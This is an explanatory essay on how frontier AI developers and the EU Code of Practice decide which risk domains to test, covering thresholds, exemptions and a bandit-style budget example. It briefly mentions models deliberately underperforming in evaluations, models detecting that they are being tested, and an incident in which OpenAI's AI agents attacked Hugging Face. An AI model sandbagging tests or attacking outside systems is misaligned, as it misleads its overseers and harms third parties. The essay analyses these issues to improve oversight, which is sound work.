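# Testing every AI risk domain or only those near a danger threshold

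## What does it mean to cover every risk domain, or only those near a threshold?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, test them for dangerous abilities before release. These tests, called evaluations, are meant to find out whether a model could, for example, help an amateur produce a pathogen or break into a well-defended computer network. Some evaluations run automatically and finish within days. The most informative ones require specialists, careful preparation and privileged access to the model, and nobody has enough of these resources to examine every model thoroughly for every kind of severe harm.

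Under a policy of minimum coverage, every listed risk domain gets a fixed amount of testing, however harmless the model looks there. Under threshold-driven testing, experts test a domain only when the model seems close to a level of ability defined as dangerous by a developer or a rule.

### Risk domains

A risk domain is a listed category of possible severe harm that testers can check a model for. The four most common come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, developed by 13 independent experts, for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's part on severe risks, defines the four domains. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk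 that a model makes these weapons much easier to develop, obtain or use, or makes an attack much worse. Cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for example by automating the search for software flaws. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

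*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found an emerging consensus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, with every member covering at least two of these. Manipulation was not on the list. The Forum reserves special treatment for risks that meet four conditions: the model adds to the risk that existing tools already pose, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it would happen too fast, or be too hard to reverse, for a later remedy.

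A duty to test "every domain" covers only the domains on whichever list is used, and critics of the European list object that it is too narrow. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a 2025 analysis of the Code, finds that its four categories largely follow the traditional concerns of AI safety and almost ignore fundamental rights. Even a domain that appears on every list can be vague. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that loss of control now appears in legislation, in the Code and in company policies, although policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of the term. The House of Lords Library adds that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk.

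Within a domain, testers can look for a capability (what a model can do) or a propensity (what it tends to do). Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) asked developers to test for both in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. A model that can write working malware but never does so unprompted has the capability without the propensity. For weapons, capability matters most because a malicious user can supply the intent. Loss of control depends far more on the model's own tendencies.

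A modest score for general ability is weak evidence about what a model will tend to do, which matters for anyone who wants to skip testing a domain because a model looks unimpressive. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared how safely models behaved with their ratings on a popular measure of general ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's risk assessment of one of its coding models, warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale.

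### Thresholds and the gap

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a domain at which a developer or a rule calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum cites an example from Meta, "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that proficiency could help someone develop a biological weapon.

Company frameworks attach "if-then" consequences to thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer studies that domain more rigorously and strengthens its safeguards and security. The developer must then judge whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it. If not, it pauses or restricts the work. According to the Forum, crossing a threshold marks the start of a phase of heightened risk. It does not mean that harm will follow. The Forum also says that fixing the consequences in advance keeps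 developers from building costly safeguards too early or too late.

The gap is the estimated distance between a model's ability in a domain and that domain's threshold. A gap that is large enough when models improve slowly can be far too small when they improve quickly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for "early warning evaluations", in which the company sets an alert level meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next risk assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert level.

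Estimating the gap also requires knowing where the threshold is, and many thresholds are vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives the example of a model that can automate attacks on hardened targets. Industry thresholds often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Many also measure a new model against existing AI systems, so the threshold moves as the field advances. Two competent teams could test the same model, agree on every score, and still disagree about whether it is close to the threshold.

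### Light tests and deep assessments

A light test is cheap and mostly automated. It may be a set of questions or a scripted task for a model that can use software tools. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists scores of 22.0% for human experts, 23.8% (give or take 6.2 points) for Meta's coding model, and 40.7% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

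On written tests, a coding model performs about as well as virologists do. This does not show that it could guide a beginner through the same work in a laboratory, where manual skill, equipment and materials also matter. Low scores need equally careful interpretation, because a model may have refused to answer, been prompted poorly or deliberately underperformed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

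A deep assessment requires costly expert work, such as red-teaming or an uplift trial. In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial on biological weapons, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes it, one group of biology novices gets access to the model and a control group gets only ordinary online resources. Both groups attempt the same technical tasks, which are safe stand-ins for steps in engineering a pathogen. The uplift is the difference in their success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a rapid shift in this field from qualitative demonstrations to randomised controlled trials.

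Even a trial's results can be disputed. With too few participants, statistical noise can hide a real effect. Organisers also give volunteers things a criminal would have to find alone, such as a laboratory and a clearly stated goal. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible, or even insightful, for every model. It suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from AI models as a whole.

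Qualified people are the scarcest resource. The Code expects evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. It suggests several signs of this expertise, including a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised test method, or three years' work in the field. A virologist who meets that standard is of little use in a cyber evaluation. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting describe the market for world-class technical talent interested in government work as extremely tight. They wanted the AI safety unit at the European AI Office, which oversees these rules, to grow to 100 staff.

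Time is short because much of the work has to wait for a nearly finished model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that testing for specific dangerous skills takes from a few days to a couple of weeks once testers receive the candidate model, and longer if something worrying turns up. Access is also a problem, because testers often need a version with reduced safety restrictions, and sometimes a view of its internal workings, to see what the model can really do. A developer would least want that version leaked, which is a reason to keep the number of testers small.

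### Four choices inside one policy

"Test every domain" sounds like a single rule. It is really four choices, and each has a wide range of defensible answers.

A developer first has to decide which domains to include. It could use the Code's four, the Forum's three, or the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, including political strategy and a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

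Coverage also depends on which models are tested. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, its term for the most serious class, if training it took more than 10^25 floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Code's chairs wrote with about 5 to 15 providers in mind, and warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. Some developers set their own compute threshold and skip these assessments for models below it, unless a model has a speciality that calls for a closer look, such as training mainly on biological sequences.

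The depth of testing varies even more. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents something close to a bare minimum. Its software runs every model under the same fixed conditions on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted under the Code's four risks. An uplift trial in each domain would also count as minimum coverage but would take far more effort. Ready-made light tests are also unevenly spread across the risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped public benchmark questions to the four risks and found that only 1.7% concerned CBRN risk as a whole, and just 17 questions concerned CBRN capabilities in particular.

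The remaining choice is how often to test. Testers can run tests on a fixed schedule, at each stage of development, after a given increase in training compute, or only before release. The interval affects the detection delay, the time between a model crossing a threshold and a test showing it. With one test a year, that delay can be almost twelve months. A model can cross a threshold without changing, because users find better prompts and build better tools that may make new abilities accessible months after launch.

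One supporter of minimum coverage may want each flagship release tested with a set of questions in four domains, while another wants specialists to probe nine domains in every large model twice a year. An objection that is decisive against the larger programme may not apply to the smaller one.

In threshold-driven testing, the answers to the same four questions depend on the gap. Experts work only in the domains where the gap looks small. They concentrate on models near or beyond the current frontier, test deeply enough to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and start when a trigger occurs. A trigger is a specified result or event that requires the tester to move from light tests to a deep assessment.

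Testing only the domains near a threshold requires someone to estimate how far the model is from each threshold before expert testing begins. If the estimate comes from a light test in each domain, the developer is already providing a limited form of minimum coverage. The alternative is to infer it from general ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers choosing benchmarks in mathematics, science and problem-solving because scores there tend to correlate with performance in specialised fields, which reduces the need for exhaustive testing in the dangerous ones. The choice between the two policies depends on whether that inference is reliable enough to leave a domain without its own test.

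### From the 2023 proposals to today's mixtures

Both ideas appear in a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They wanted a portfolio of evaluations that would cover "as many plausible extreme risk threat models as possible", with tests of widely varying difficulty so that researchers could track a model's progress towards possible danger thresholds. They acknowledged that nobody can foresee every route to disaster, that some abilities appear only at larger scale, and that the supply of outside evaluators was underdeveloped.

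AI companies soon began to organise their safety policies around thresholds. In late 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI the first version of its Preparedness Framework, while METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a primer on such policies. More than a dozen companies published similar policies after signing safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The European Code of July 2025 kept thresholds but added a fixed list of four risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these risks a "mandatory floor" for providers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Code also scales scrutiny to the level of risk, so these providers must assess all four risks but not always in the same depth.

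Company practice is similarly mixed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that appears far from any threshold can improve modestly without a deep assessment. But many developers may also decide in advance that a certain jump in performance, or a certain period of time, will trigger fuller testing "regardless of perceived distance from thresholds". Few documents defend always testing every domain or only ever testing those near a threshold, and the current disagreement is about how to balance the two.

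There are three arguments for testing every domain and one for testing only those near a threshold. First, if nobody tests a domain, the lack of evidence of danger there doesn't show that it is safe. Second, repeated measurements on the same scale show how fast the gap to a threshold is closing, which a single measurement cannot do. Third, abilities sometimes appear suddenly or in unexpected places, making the estimated gap wrong just when people are relying on it. The argument for testing only domains near a threshold is that the hours experts spend on remote dangers are unavailable for nearer ones.

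## What must developers test in every domain today?

The European Union's Code of Practice requires more testing than Google's and OpenAI's frameworks do. By default, it requires a full assessment of four risk domains, but it relaxes some duties for a model that closely resembles a safe predecessor. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary code, so it binds only the providers that sign it.

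Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, but later versions get one only if they have changed enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) guarantees measurement in three domains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in Europe and California, covers all four of the Code's risks but doesn't commit OpenAI to testing each one before release.

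| Scheme | Always tested | What brings more testing | What a developer may skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (European Commission) | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, before release | Worrying light tests, incidents, material changes to the model; a six-monthly update for a provider's most capable models | Outside evaluators, for any risk where the model is "similarly safe or safer" |
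| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research and misalignment, before a new frontier model's first outside release | A material gain in ability that could undermine the case for release; an alert threshold | A full assessment of later versions without such a gain, and of some low-risk releases |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, at each covered release | Signs that a model may have reached a threshold; periodic expert checks | Routine measurement of "Research Categories", such as nuclear risk and autonomous replication |
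| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Automated tests that approximate whether a model has reached a new risk tier | Signs that it may have done so | Tests for harmful manipulation before release |

### Four domains that no signatory can drop

A provider that signs the Code first lists the systemic risks its model might pose, which partly requires judgement. The provider considers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as major accidents, damage to mental health and concentration of power. It then examines the nature and possible sources of each risk and keeps the ones it considers systemic.

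Measure 2.1 of the Code requires every provider to include four risks on its list: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A provider can't drop CBRN even if its model is bad at chemistry. But if it concludes that the model poses no systemic risk to mental health, the Code requires no mental health tests.

Commitment 3 requires a separate analysis of every risk on the list. For each risk, the provider must gather background information, such as research literature and records of past incidents. It must also test the model, work out how the model could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be, and monitor the model after release. Neither a good literature review nor monitoring can replace testing.

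Measure 3.2 requires providers to use testing methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. It also requires some open-ended testing, so that testers might find abilities and behaviour that nobody thought to write a question about.

Appendix 3 requires results to be accurate in the test setting, carry over to real use, and come out the same when someone repeats the test. Testers must also work to bring out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and give it the tools it will have in real products. If a provider plans to sell the model inside an agent that can browse the web and run code, testing it as a chatbot without those tools isn't enough. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The Code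 describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

In addition to running its own tests, the provider must bring in qualified independent evaluators for each risk. It can go without them only if the exemption for similar models applies, or if it looked early, for example through a public call, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people are qualified in some of these fields, so providers may need the second exception fairly often.

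The Code also makes it hard to avoid estimating the gap. For each of the four risks, a provider has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A provider can hardly show that its model is below the next tier for manipulation without testing manipulation. For risks it added to the list itself, a provider can use other criteria if tiers don't suit.

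Even so, the Code doesn't require an uplift trial in every domain. It has strict rules about who tests and how carefully, but it lets providers choose methods appropriate for the model and the risk. Its examples of suitable methods range from question sets to uplift studies. A provider could therefore comply by running an uplift trial in biology and automated tests for manipulation.

A provider can also meet the state-of-the-art standard and still learn little about the risk in a domain if the best available test for it is poor.

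### Light tests between full assessments

An assessment before release covers a model at only one point in time. The Code therefore calls for providers to run lighter tests throughout the model's life, including during development. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. Each provider chooses the "trigger points" for these lighter tests, such as fixed intervals, a certain increase in training compute, or the addition of new tools.

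The provider must widen the assessment, deepen it or repeat it in full, depending on what it learns from the light tests, the monitoring and any serious incidents. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires providers to explain in advance when they will run light tests, but not which score would oblige them to call in experts. This gives a provider that wants to avoid an expensive assessment some room to decide that a result isn't worrying enough to require one.

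A provider must repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its original case for release. These grounds can include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a near miss involving a similar model, or much better evaluation methods. Better evaluation methods can make a new assessment necessary even if neither the model nor its use has changed. If a deliberate change to the model undermines the case for release, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

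At least every six months, a provider must also send the European AI Office an updated report on its most capable models, based on a full assessment. This isn't required if a model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk on the list. The provider may reuse any earlier work that is still valid, so an update doesn't necessarily require four new rounds of red-teaming.

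### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 is the closest the Code comes to threshold-driven testing, but the provider compares its model with another model rather than a threshold.

Suppose a company has fully assessed a flagship model and now wants to release a smaller, cheaper one. For cyber offence, the smaller model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

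- The company can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the smaller model to cause harm through cyber offence.
- The smaller model scores no higher than the flagship on light benchmarks of both general ability and cyber ability. The company may disregard minor increases that add no material risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

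The company has to repeat the exercise for each risk. The smaller model might qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation, perhaps because the company trained it to be a more engaging companion.

The Code requires a benchmark specific to the risk, so a developer can't infer from mediocre mathematics scores that a model is harmless in biology. The developer must also run at least a light test of CBRN ability. Even the Code's least demanding option therefore includes a form of minimum coverage.

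The exemption mainly reduces outside scrutiny. For an exempt risk, the provider doesn't have to hire independent evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates. No clause removes the requirement for the provider's own evaluations under Measure 3.2. The appendix refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, so a provider might argue for less internal testing too, but the Code doesn't explicitly give it that right.

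The reference model doesn't always need a full assessment. A company can use any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided that it knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. But a new model can't score materially higher than its reference, so a reference that old is useful only for models that are weak by today's standards.

The condition on propensities is a bigger problem. PropensityBench found a very low correlation between ability and propensity, which suggests that ability benchmarks are a poor guide to what a model tends to do. A provider that has never tested a model's propensities will not know of any differences in them. The appendix requires a wide enough safety margin where information is lacking, but nobody has a good way to calculate that margin for an unmeasured tendency.

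### Google's full assessment at first release

Google organises its framework around capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant rather than severe risk. Google has defined levels for CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of machine-learning research and misalignment. Misalignment here covers the danger that a model works against human control.

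Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google assesses the model's abilities against these levels. The assessment centers on early warning evaluations, in which testers give the model the tools and computing power that people will probably use with it. For each critical level, Google also sets an alert threshold as an early warning.

After minimum coverage at first release, further testing depends on alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google estimates how far the model is from the critical level and analyses the risk, with internal and outside experts as needed. If Google finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but it leaves the decision to the company that wants to release the model.

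Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if it also believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To check for a gain, staff look at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on benchmarks of general ability. They may also run light versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

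The word "may" means that Google guarantees a check for general change in a later version, but no test in any particular domain. This approach infers specific danger from general ability, which the Code does not accept on its own. Suppose Google retrained a model's conversational style, and the model became much more persuasive while its science and coding scores stayed flat. The general benchmarks would not show the change, and Google would discover it before release only if someone chose to run the manipulation test.

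For both Google and the Code, whether to reassess a model depends partly on whether something has materially undermined the earlier case for release. But Google's rule for later versions also requires a gain in ability, while under the Code a near miss, a new way of using the model or a better test can be enough. Google plans to learn from incidents and from monitoring after release, and may update its assessments accordingly, but these events don't automatically trigger another full assessment.

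Google gives no figure for a "material" gain. The late 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, did put numbers on a similar decision. A preliminary assessment checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in the risk domains matched a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also qualified once six months' worth of further training and better elicitation techniques had accumulated. These numbers were somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least ask whether a model had passed them, which they can't do with Google's "material" gain.

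Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a threshold. This exemption is fairly cautious because it doesn't rely on the model being below the threshold. For models behind the frontier, Google may use its check for general change to decide whether they need a full assessment.

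Google doesn't treat its four domains equally either. It describes its manipulation threshold as exploratory and its manipulation research as early-stage. For machine-learning research, it may rely partly on how much its models have sped up its own work. Google reasons that outsiders could put more effort than its testers into bringing out a model's ability in biology or hacking, but are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. In that domain, experience inside the company may be better evidence than a benchmark.

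### OpenAI's three tracked domains

OpenAI divides dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories and Research Categories. The tracked ones are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these at each release that its framework covers. The research ones are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. For these, OpenAI commits to developing better tests and clearer accounts of how they could cause harm, but not to measuring them at each release. The revision that introduced these categories also moved persuasion out of the framework.

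OpenAI makes a risk a Tracked Category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring that a risk be measurable makes practical sense, since a company can't run a test that doesn't exist. But it also means that OpenAI guarantees the least testing for some of the dangers it understands least. A supporter of minimum coverage would want those dangers to get the most testing, or at least a rough test for each while better ones are under development.

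Some Research Categories become relevant when a model crosses a threshold elsewhere. To address the risk of long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches a threshold in any tracked category. The company may therefore have to examine how a model might act without human direction because of a result in cybersecurity. This is a reasonable way to use scarce staff if the autonomous behaviour would be dangerous mainly because the model can also hack. It is less reassuring for autonomous replication, which OpenAI defines as a route to severe harm that doesn't depend on the tracked abilities.

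For the tracked categories, OpenAI combines routine automated tests with occasional deeper ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that can keep up. Experts carry out "deep dives" to make sure that the automated tests measure the right things. The deep dives are useful even when no model is near a threshold, because without them nobody would know whether a low score on an automated test still means what it used to.

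The framework has only about two pages on how OpenAI measures capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the revision, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. It also calls the tests in OpenAI's system cards, the reports published alongside its models, "a mixed bag". The objection is fair as far as guarantees go, because a promise to measure cybersecurity at each release can mean very different amounts of work, depending on which tests the company runs.

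### Where OpenAI's practice and the Code diverge

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document sets a much lower threshold, including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

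OpenAI runs automated tests on every model covered by its framework before release. It decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a new risk tier. Low scores can help rule that out, but high scores don't prove that the model has reached the tier, so OpenAI also considers further evidence, such as red-teaming by experts and resource-intensive evaluations by outside organisations.

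OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. A developer that does this can apply the stronger safeguards straight away and have experts assess the model later, or not at all. The model may not need those safeguards, but applying them could still cost less than a deep assessment.

OpenAI departs furthest from the Code on harmful manipulation. The company says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. Its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage, and it argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing the model beforehand. The public document contains tables of risk tiers for the other three domains but none for manipulation.

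OpenAI's view has some merit. An influence operation needs accounts, an audience and coordination, and investigators may find those more easily in real use than in a laboratory. But monitoring can find a problem only after the model is available. It also requires the developer to see what users do, which is impossible when people run open-weight models on their own computers, and OpenAI has released such models.

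The position is also hard to reconcile with the Code's text. The Code requires an evaluation, an estimate of harm and measurable tiers for each of the four risks, and it also requires monitoring. OpenAI's public document is only a summary, and the version that goes to the AI Office may contain more. If it doesn't, OpenAI is presenting its framework as a way of following the Code while omitting manipulation, which is on the Code's list so that no provider can leave it out. Google does have a threshold for manipulation, though an exploratory one, and includes it in the assessment before first release.

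Nuclear and radiological risks pose a different problem, because a company that reports having tested CBRN may have tested mostly biology. Both companies and the Code list CBRN as a single domain, but OpenAI prioritises biological tests and also uses them as indicators for chemical threats. It points out that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, scarce materials and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The Code partly addresses this by listing "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example of a suitable method. Someone who wants every domain covered would have to ask separately about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

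### Astra and the question of timing

OpenAI's Astra model shows how testing deepens when a model nears a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, the higher of its two thresholds. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. In OpenAI's judgement, a suitably equipped Astra could find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many hardened targets without human direction.

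The sequence worked roughly as intended under OpenAI's framework. Early results meant the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, more intensive work followed, and a firmer judgement came less than four weeks later. But Astra is limited evidence for threshold-driven testing in general, because every developer watches cybersecurity closely and OpenAI measures it at every covered release. The case is no guide to how long a similar jump would go unnoticed in a domain that OpenAI doesn't routinely measure.

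Astra also draws attention to the timing of the guaranteed tests. Google's full assessment is due before the first outside release, and the Code's before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra and an incident in which the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It describes the risks of highly capable systems as growing and calls for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. If a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, a full assessment just before release comes too late. The Code's light tests during development help, but each provider chooses when to run them.

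On 18 August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). When OpenAI classified Astra two weeks later, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version. The framework's three tracked categories, and its lack of any guaranteed measurement for the research categories, may therefore change soon.

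### What outsiders can check

Under the Code, the AI Office should be able to tell whether a provider's claim that a model is "below the threshold" rests on an afternoon of automated questions or a month of expert work. The provider's report must contain all relevant evaluation results and explain how testers brought out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the access and resources that evaluators had. If the provider used the exemption for similar models, it must show that the model met the conditions.

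The public gets much less. Providers have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier model, as it did for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5, but it decides how much detail to include.

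As a result, the public knows least about the models that received the least outside testing. If a provider wrongly classifies a model as similar to a safe one, independent evaluators may never examine it, and outside researchers may not learn that the provider used the exemption. The AI Office would then be the only outside body able to notice the mistake.

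## Why concentrate testing near thresholds?

Google, OpenAI and the European Code all let a developer do less testing where danger looks remote. The argument for this is that a test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. When a model is far below a threshold, its developer will release it without extra safeguards after almost any plausible result. If the model is far above the threshold, the developer will add them regardless. A result is most likely to change the decision when the model is near the threshold, so experts' time is most useful there.

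Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, apply this reasoning to the design of individual tests. They want evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before building it. In their example, the decision is whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. If the region has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario. If the danger begins when the system's code can spread through a network and do damage in 10% of attempts, the tests should be about that hard. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing at the threshold and within a margin of it, and sometimes adding easier tests to show how quickly models are approaching it.

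### The thresholding bandit

Statisticians study a simplified version of this problem. A player faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and, after a fixed number of pulls, must say which machines pay more than a set amount on average. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare the task to an exam, in which everyone above the pass mark passes, rather than a contest for the top places. In AI testing, each machine is a risk domain, each pull is a day of expert work, and the set amount is the capability threshold. The paper's algorithm also works when each machine has a different threshold, as risk domains do.

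Each pull gives a noisy reading, and the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If one machine is half as far from the pass mark as another, the player needs four times as many pulls to be equally sure whether it passes. A near-optimal plan gives each machine a number of pulls proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the machine's distance from the pass mark. Equal allocation is best only when the gaps are about the same.

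The player doesn't know the gaps at the start, so Locatelli and colleagues' algorithm begins by pulling every machine once. Before each later pull, it multiplies each machine's estimated gap by the square root of its number of pulls so far, then chooses the machine with the lowest result. This favors machines that look close to the pass mark or have had few pulls. With a large enough budget, the algorithm's chance of a mistake falls as fast as any algorithm's can, up to a constant factor in the exponent. In simulations with ten machines and 500 pulls, only methods given information about the problem's difficulty did better.

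Even a method designed to concentrate effort therefore takes a reading everywhere first.

### How to spend 200 expert-days

In this invented example, a company has 200 expert-days to divide among four domains. On a common scale, its model's distance from the threshold is 0.1 in cyber, 0.2 in biology, 0.4 in AI research and 0.8 in manipulation. After T days of work in a domain, its estimate of the distance has a standard error (the typical size of error) of 0.5/√T, which is 0.1 after 25 days and 0.05 after 100. Errors follow a bell curve and are independent across domains. The last column shows the chance that the company places at least one domain on the wrong side of its threshold.

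| Split | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Manipulation | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 8.1% |
| Proportional to 1/gap² | 150.6 | 37.6 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 2.8% |
| Minimum of 10 days | 144 | 36 | 10 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Minimum of 25 days | 120 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 2.8% |
| Minimum of 40 days | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4.2% |

With an equal split, nearly all of the risk of a mistake is in cyber. Fifty days of testing leave a standard error of about 0.07 in cyber, which is large compared with a gap of 0.1, so the company gets cyber wrong 7.9% of the time. It also spends 50 days on manipulation, although three days would give the right answer more than 99% of the time. Moving most of those days to cyber cuts the total chance of a mistake by about two thirds.

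A minimum of 10 days in every domain does slightly better still. Under the 1/gap² split, each domain has the same 0.7% chance of a mistake, but an extra day reduces that chance most where the gap is large, because a modest improvement in precision is enough to show which side of the threshold the domain is on. Increasing manipulation testing from 2.4 days to 10 almost eliminates the chance of a mistake there. Taking the extra days from cyber and biology raises the chance of a mistake in each by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

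Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, minimise the expected number of machines that a player misjudges. They find that the best plan gives machines with large gaps somewhat more pulls than the 1/gap² rule does. Their algorithm includes an extra term that favours these machines and those with few pulls so far. In the 200-day example, the best split is about 132 days for cyber, 47 for biology, 16 for AI research and 5 for manipulation, with a 1.5% chance of a mistake.

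A larger minimum soon stops helping. At 25 days per domain, the company does no better than with the 1/gap² split. At 40 days, its chance of a mistake is nearly twice as high as with a minimum of 10, because the extra work in AI research and manipulation confirms what the company already knew while cyber loses 64 days. A ten-day minimum takes a fifth of the budget with four domains and all of it with twenty. Tao and colleagues also show that an equal split can need a far larger budget to make as few mistakes as the best method, by a factor that grows with the number of machines.

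The example supports a small minimum of testing in every domain, but it gives little indication of how many days that should be. The number depends on how much a day of expert work reduces the error, and nobody has published that figure for dangerous-capability tests.

### When to apply safeguards without waiting for an answer

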